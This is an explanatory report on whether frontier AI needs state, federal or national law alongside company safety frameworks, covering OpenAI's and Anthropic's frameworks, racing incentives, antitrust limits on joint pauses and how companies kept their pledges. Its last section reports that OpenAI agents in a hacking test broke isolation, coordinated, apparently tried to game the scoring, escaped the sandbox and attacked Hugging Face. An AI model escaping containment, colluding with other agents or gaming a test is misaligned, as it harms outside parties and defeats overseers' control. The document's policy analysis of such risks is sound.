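# Whether frontier AI needs a state, federal or national law alongside company safety frameworks

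## Company safety frameworks and the kinds of law that could accompany them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each has written a safety framework, a document that lists the severe dangers it tests its models for, which test results will lead it to act, and what it will do in response. No law required the first companies to write one, and a company can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever it likes.

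California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The European Union has binding rules for the most capable models on its market. The US Congress has several bills before it but had passed none as of December 2026. Companies, state governments, the White House and researchers disagree about whether the frameworks need an accompanying law and which government should write it.

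### What counts as a frontier model

*What is California's AI safety law?*, a Brookings Institution commentary, describes frontier models as large, general-purpose systems trained on vast datasets and used for many applications. The same model may tutor a student, write software and help a chemist plan an experiment, so its maker cannot foresee every use.

A statute must define the models it covers more precisely than "most capable". US laws and bills usually set a compute threshold, based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is most often 10^26 operations. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, while a data centre running 100,000 such chips at full speed would take twelve days. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Many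 laws add a test based on company size. California puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which Brookings estimates to be five to eight companies.

Compute thresholds are convenient for lawmakers because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before anyone has tested the model. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and Brookings reports that critics worry companies will train models to just below the threshold. Safety frameworks instead depend mainly on what a model can do.

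### From a named risk to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a good example, because one danger, biological and chemical weapons, can be followed through it from start to finish.

OpenAI first decides which dangers to track. There must be a plausible way for the model to lead to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, out of reach with older tools (OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of a baseline), and either happen at once or be impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a far higher threshold than in American frontier laws, where a catastrophe usually starts at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.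 Its main fear about biological and chemical weapons is that terrorists without state backing could use known agents more often.

The tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release of the weapon. Testers check whether the model gives useful information, such as how to fix a failed laboratory process, and whether it can handle practical steps such as ordering materials online. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker may find a way past refusals. OpenAI runs automated tests first. If those leave doubt, it can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. It still treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after it is released.

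OpenAI uses two capability thresholds for biological and chemical threats. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, meaningful help towards making a known threat, compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to the right equipment, it could carry out the whole process without a human. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores point to a threshold, but it judges all the evidence before finding that a model has reached one.

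A High finding requires OpenAI to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model to outsiders. To prevent misuse, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests and resist "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model out of refusing), monitor use and ban offenders, or restrict access to people it trusts. A Critical finding is meant to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet that level.

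The scale is in use, at least for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a second case from November, in which OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers.

The last step is the decision, which OpenAI makes almost entirely in-house. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. He may accept any remaining risk and may decide without the group's participation, but the board can reverse him. Outside experts may test the model or its safeguards if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers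 are available, but they have no vote in the decision.

Anthropic's procedure differs in many details but leads to a similar result. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may build or release. The board must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. At both companies, an executive who is also responsible for commercial success makes the first decision, and much of the argument for a law starts from that fact.

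### How the frameworks came about

Anthropic released the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. The company originally promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, but has since narrowed that promise. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it called a living document for tracking and guarding against catastrophic risks.

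In May 2024 the practice spread beyond the companies that had started it, when leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts 20 signatories. They agreed to write a safety framework, assess the risks of their models, reduce those risks, and publish the framework, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. The commitments also cover security, such as protecting model weights from theft, but they are not legally binding and lack the whistleblower protections that most of the other texts contain. CSIS places them among the lightest of the nine and thinks their wording probably came out of weeks of negotiation with the companies. The four steps the signatories agreed to appear in all nine texts, including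 the later state bills, so American legislators have largely been writing into law what companies had already said they would do.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the ninth version since 2023. OpenAI's latest published framework is version 2, from April 2025; Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new version was in preparation. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in 2025, and xAI published its Risk Management Framework the same year.

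Laws have already begun to change these documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control over a model. Neither is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had expressly moved persuasion out of that document in 2025. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address any legal requirement that goes beyond its policy. So when a law requires a company to follow "its framework", it matters which document the law refers to.

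### Five things a law can do

The lightest kind of law lets a company make all the decisions but requires it to disclose them. In the biological example, OpenAI would have to publish its definition of "High", summarise its test results and report serious incidents, but it could still define "High" as it saw fit. Brookings presents California's statute mainly as a law of this kind, which gathers evidence for later rules without restricting what companies build.

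A law can also make a company keep its own plan. Suppose a developer has written that it will not release a model at the High level without safeguards, and then releases one without them. It risks embarrassment if the framework is voluntary, but under a law of this type a state attorney general could seek a penalty. The company still writes the plan, so it can make its promises vague and therefore easier to keep.

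A law could go further and have a legislature or regulator set the standard itself, deciding which dangers count, where the threshold lies and which safeguards are good enough. Companies now decide these matters separately. OpenAI considers how much more a model helps a novice make biological or chemical weapons than the tools available in 2021 would. Anthropic has a similar threshold for models that significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons, but it gives no baseline year and requires serious potential for catastrophic damage. The two companies could therefore test the same model and classify it differently. A common standard would end that, but it would put into law a measurement that its developers are still revising.

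Outside checks are of two kinds. A compliance audit establishes whether the company followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The other kind judges whether the safeguards are adequate, which is harder because the reviewer must assess the danger as well as the procedure. Anthropic voluntarily does some of both. It commissions a yearly review of whether it kept to its main procedures, and it commits to a full outside review of a risk report when the report covers models that can automate AI research and omits information that matters to the assessment. Lawmakers have not settled on either kind. CSIS describes how a requirement for third-party evaluation was added to and then removed from the bills in both California and New York, while Illinois kept one.

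Finally, a law can let the government refuse permission to release a model or order its developer to withdraw it. American states have moved away from anything close to this. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS counts that requirement among the bill's most controversial provisions. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has revived the requirement. The federal government has some powers of this kind under other laws. In June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

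One statute can combine several of these functions, and a person may well favour some and oppose others. For example, someone might want companies to publish their test results but not want an official to approve each release.

### Who can make the law

A US state can regulate companies that do business there, within constitutional limits that lawyers dispute. Congress can legislate for the whole country. The European Union makes law for its 27 member states, and that law also applies to foreign companies that offer their models there. A treaty binds governments, which must then make the companies in their territory comply.

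In the United States, when state and federal law conflict, valid federal law displaces state law, which is known as preemption. For example, federal law sets a minimum hourly wage for most workers. This minimum is a floor, so states cannot excuse employers from it, but they can require higher pay, and many do. If Congress barred states from requiring more than the federal minimum, that minimum would also become a ceiling, and the higher state minimums would lose their force. Congress could even forbid states to set a minimum wage and set none itself, which would leave workers with no minimum wage.

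According to CSIS, Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework that would preempt present and future state rules. How much protection the public would gain or lose from such a law depends on both what the federal standard contains and the state rules it would displace.

Some companies have begun to call for more than separate frameworks. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports a proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want developers to share common safety standards and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies do not fall behind careless ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*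 (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put forward ideas for legislation hours before the OpenAI proposal.

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others:

1. Are company frameworks enough on their own?
2. If they are not, what would a law add?
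3. Which government should make it?
4. How far can that law reach, given that developers can work in other states and other countries?

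## Why competition can undo a voluntary safety commitment

The main argument for a law is that competition gives each company a reason to weaken its voluntary framework. The argument has five steps:

1. Safety work takes time. A lab (the usual name for a company that develops frontier models) that spends two extra months on testing releases its model two months later.
2. Rivals gain from the delay, because they can win customers and investors in the meantime.
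3. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on outsiders, who neither built it nor bought it.
4. Each lab therefore has reason to take fewer precautions than all of them together, and the public, would prefer.
5. A penalty that applies to every lab removes that reason, because a lab that skips the safety work no longer comes out ahead.

### Two labs and one safety step

Suppose labs A and B have each promised to run an extra month of tests before releasing a model. Each can keep its promise or skip the tests. The numbers below are invented and show how well each lab does, with A's result first.

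| | B holds | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A skips** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B holds, A gets 6 by holding and 8 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 2 by holding and 3 by skipping. A does better by skipping in either case, and so does B. Both therefore skip and get 3 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither lab is reckless and both meant their promises.

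Now suppose a law sets a fine of 5 for skipping the tests, and the regulator catches half of the labs that skip. The expected fine for skipping is then 2.5. If B holds, A can expect 5.5 from skipping and 6 from holding. If B skips, A can expect 0.5 from skipping and 2 from holding. A now does better by holding, whatever B does.

A weaker law might achieve much less. The average penalty has to exceed 2, which is what a lab gains by skipping while the other holds, so a regulator that charges a fine of 5 must catch more than 40% of violations. If it catches 30%, the average penalty is 1.5 and each lab does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one lab keeps the promise and ends up worse off than its competitor. If it catches 10%, both labs skip and accept the occasional fine. The size of the fine matters just as much. If each point in the table were worth $1 billion, a fine of a few million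 dollars would not change what either lab does.

The table also omits effects on anyone outside the labs. Suppose another precaution would cost each lab 1 and spare the public 4 in expected harm. The labs could trust each other completely and still agree to skip it. Harm to outsiders is therefore a reason for a law even without a race, and a pact between the labs would not address it. Liability law can make a firm pay for some of that harm, but only as much as the firm can afford.

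### When a conditional pledge is enough

The case for a fine depends heavily on the payoff of 8 for skipping alone. Suppose that payoff is only 5 and the other numbers stay the same. If B holds, A now gets 6 by holding and 5 by skipping, so A holds too. If B skips, A still does better by skipping. It is therefore stable for both labs to hold or for both to skip, and which result they reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, A should hold if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to hold.

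With a conditional pledge, a lab promises to keep its safety commitment as long as its rivals keep theirs. This protects it from being the only lab still bound, and once labs can check on each other, none has a reason to break its commitment. A law might then only need to make those checks reliable.

The more rivals a lab has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will keep their commitments. If lab A has four rivals and gives each an independent 80% chance of keeping its commitment, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

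A conditional pledge can work even with the original numbers if the labs face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each lab keeps its pledge until the other skips, and then skips in every later round. A lab that breaks its pledge first gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round, so it has nothing to gain overall if it values each round at least 40% as much as the one before. But the threat fails if the other lab doesn't notice the breach, or if a lab expects a single lead to decide the race.

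### Which case fits the industry

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and more enmity between them can raise the risk of a disaster, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. The risk also rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This suggests that inspectors who check a pledge should report whether a lab has kept its safeguards, but reveal as little as possible about how far ahead it is.

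*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which all companies would gain from cooperating but each believes it should defect. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain less from defecting while others cooperate, lose less from cooperating while others defect, or trust each other more. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that private and public interests conflict only under some combinations of risk and timing. In some of the slower races it modelled, society gained from more risk-taking, so applying a safety rule to every race could do harm.

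No model can supply the real payoffs, so we have to infer them from what the companies say and do. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. According to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), they acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

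Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the employees' statement fits the milder game equally well. In both games, a lab that is alone in keeping its safety commitment gets a payoff of 2, the worst available. The games differ in whether a lab would still break its commitment if its rivals kept theirs.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) calls this statement striking from a market leader. If Anthropic means it, the company is in the milder game, but a lab that planned to skip the pause would also want its rivals to believe it would join. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept the companies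 in the same order would suit the leader more than anyone else. Anthropic has also narrowed its earlier promise to act whatever its rivals did, which points towards the harsher game.

The oldest test of whether competition stops labs from pausing is hard to interpret. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in AI training. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that no lab could be confident the others would follow. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. If he is right, the labs may have seen no benefit in pausing even together, and the episode is weak evidence about the effect of competition.

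Companies sometimes hold back without a pact. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its own model training. But by then continuing had become risky for OpenAI itself, so the pause differs from slowing down to protect other people.

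Reputation, customers, insurers and staff can all make skipping less attractive. In the example, cutting the reward for skipping alone by 3 turns the harsher game into the milder one. A business customer may avoid a supplier whose agents have attacked another company, but customers mainly care about harm to themselves. Insurers can charge a careless lab more, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price. Employees know more about what happens inside a lab and are hard to replace, which should give them more influence than customers or insurers. Yet the employees who signed the July statement asked the government for help because they did not think their employers could slow down alone.

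Other industries offer a little guidance. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference with the Boeing 737 Max. The conference did much to keep early genetic engineering from advancing faster than knowledge of its risks, while Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Boeing is the closer parallel to AI companies, because the scientists at Asilomar competed for discoveries but had no market share to lose. But Boeing's aircraft needed federal certification, so the case also shows that a law can fail to stop a company from hiding a product's limitations under competitive pressure.

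The milder game probably describes safety steps that take a lab little time, while the harsher one probably describes long delays to a valuable model. The companies' behaviour in September 2026 is consistent with this.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, though he did not call for a halt to training. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and this process could move faster than people's ability to control it. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do with greater abilities. He thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

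Under the plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman said OpenAI would match it. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours.

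A company can let evaluators in without delaying a model by much. Limits on progress would cause a longer delay, and Amodei did not promise to adopt them alone. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested that companies might jointly limit the computing power used in training, the nature of the training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would need government support, and a footnote mentions government mediation or waivers of antitrust law.

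### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds outright, and an agreement to limit output is usually one of them. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

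Safety might not be an accepted defence even if a court weighed benefits and harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might treat a closely monitored AI pause more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company that wrongly counts on such leniency faces years of litigation and triple damages.

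The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are riskier, and a formal contract between the labs is the riskiest. The features that make a pledge believable, such as inspections, a duty to notify rivals and consequences for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

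Antitrust officials have shown little support for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large firms would use the combination to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

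The critics have a strong case where labs only want to share test methods or warnings about attacks. In 2014, federal agencies approved the sharing of similar technical information about cyber threats. But as Mondaq notes, that policy does not necessarily settle whether competitors may agree on release dates or the pace of development. Those are the parts of Amodei's plan that most need an agreement.

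The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would let companies agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI. Their only purpose would have to be reducing listed security risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. They would also have to notify the Justice Department in writing first and, if someone sued, prove their good faith. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

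These limits are real, but the bill does not require the department's approval or set a maximum length for a delay, and it keeps the notices from the public. Its explicit ban on price-fixing and market allocation covers information sharing and does not mention agreements to delay. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the measure mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and omits agreed delays from its list of key provisions.

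An antitrust exemption would help if labs are willing to restrain themselves and only need permission to make a pledge and check compliance. It would not stop a lab from staying out of the agreement and profiting from everyone else's restraint. Congress could instead require every frontier developer to stop at defined capability thresholds. Felstead thinks this would remove most of the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals, but in June he saw no sign that such a law was close.

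Amodei also prefers regulation to a pact. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes him calling regulation the most effective method because it covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Anthropic nevertheless left pacing out of the draft federal bill it gave to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could be put into law. His statement is reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

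## How far companies have kept to their own frameworks

A company can break a promise in its framework, or it can rewrite the promise before it becomes inconvenient to keep. Lawmakers need to know which happens more often, because a law that makes companies follow their own frameworks would only address broken promises. The evidence on both is limited because most of it comes from documents the companies chose to publish.

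### Scoring the promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. It splits the promise to protect model weights, for example, into cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

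The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13%. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the other results. If eleven companies met none of the three tests and no company met all three, the average cannot exceed 21%.

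A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with good security may have sound reasons not to disclose it. Other scores are too generous. A company that makes no images or audio could get all four watermarking points without doing anything, which would add 13 percentage points to its total. The study therefore measures companies' documentation more than their performance. It also cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the White House, which wrote some of the commitments vaguely and set up no way to monitor them.

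The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and covers more of what companies do. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows its results beside the White House scores.

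| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Grade for safety framework, June 2026 | Overall index score, June 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | did not sign | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | did not sign | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | did not sign | D | 0.65 |
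| DeepSeek | did not sign | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | did not sign | F | 0.33 |

The four companies in both studies rank in nearly the same order, but both methods give higher scores to companies that publish a lot, so the agreement is not very strong evidence that the order is right.

The index also offers a rough check on the Seoul commitments of 2024, whose signatories agreed to publish a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) both signed at Seoul, so they had not kept this commitment two years later.

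The reviewers found that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. xAI could therefore find a model dangerous, release it anyway and still comply with its own framework. Thresholds at the other companies are rarely numerical, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell when a company has crossed one.

The Future of Life Institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 call for a pause and one of its seven reviewers leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. It also had to assume that companies' official statements were true. The larger problem for judging whether companies kept to their frameworks is that each grade combines the quality of a framework with the company's conduct, so a company that made modest promises could keep them all and still get a D.

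The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The evidence stops a month before the year's worst known failure, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it doesn't cover that incident or the pauses that followed.

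### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic admitted to four small breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed some test tasks without amending the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and others could not confirm the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be right, but the change also made the rule easier to keep. Outsiders learned of the lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them.

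Anthropic has kept other promises that took substantial work. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage by any later model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the central pledge of its policy. The previous version, from May 2025, was in Anthropic's words a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes any promised delay depend on Anthropic's competitors:

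- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

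"Highly capable" is a high bar, meaning that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The list leaves out the case that most worries people who want a law, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case.

The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which in effect gives Anthropic's own estimate of how far a single company's promises fall short of what it considers safe. For models that could help expert teams make new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to withstand even well-resourced attackers, which it says would probably require about level 4 on a security scale from RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as the ones it already had, applied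 to more uses.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide, possibly through national regulation, which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

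People who followed the policy closely disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He granted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the post replied that the old text was clearly presented as unconditional, and called the change "massive". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

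Both sides can be right, because the old policy promised a pause and also let Anthropic withdraw that promise. But a promise the company can withdraw protects the public only while it is easy to keep, and by its own account Anthropic withdrew this one before the situation it feared had arisen. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticised the company for giving up hard commitments but preferred that it do so openly now rather than silently later. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers was harsher and thought the change had undermined every company's framework.

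Anthropic has since amended the policy four times. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In a separate amendment that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. In July it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy does not list. These changes make a pause somewhat more likely but do not restore the promise.

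A law requiring Anthropic to publish and follow its framework would probably not have stopped it from dropping the pledge. The company openly announced and explained the new version, and the old pledge no longer applied once that version took effect. To preserve the pledge, a law would have had to set its own minimum standard. Such a law would also have applied to Anthropic's competitors, which would have removed the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping the pledge.

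### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced an exception to the company's safeguard requirements. OpenAI might adjust them if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

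The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a rival releases a model that gives novices real help in making a known biological weapon. Anyone who wants that help can now get it from the rival, so OpenAI could honestly conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A third lab could then reason the same way, and if the rival later fixed its model, OpenAI and the third lab would still be offering the help. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, but it could still lower its safeguards nearly to the level of a careless rival's.

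The Future of Life Institute's reviewers treat this clause and Anthropic's new policy as examples of the same retreat. But OpenAI's text is now stricter on this point, because its requirements stay in force until it has justified an exception, whereas Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with a careless competitor.

OpenAI may drop the clause when it rewrites the framework, much of which dates back to 2023 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It could also narrow or widen the exception, and it would not have to meet the clause's conditions to make any of these changes.

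### The breaches during testing

Until July 2026 the debate over frameworks was mostly about what companies might do in a dangerous situation. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. The following month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to understand how the test was scored.

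OpenAI's explanation suggests that a safeguard was too weak, not that somebody skipped a step. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (sealed test environments) alone. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* likewise reports that the company found its earlier safety assumptions too weak. If that account is complete, OpenAI could have passed a compliance audit on 10 July. A reviewer with the power to judge the test environment itself might have stopped the attack, but only by noticing a weakness that OpenAI's engineers had missed.

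Using evidence gathered before the attack, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model inside the company before broad internal use began. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing of a model was completed only after a period of such use. The recommendation was loosely related to the breach, but it concerned employees' everyday use of models more than the security of tests, so following it might not have prevented the breach.

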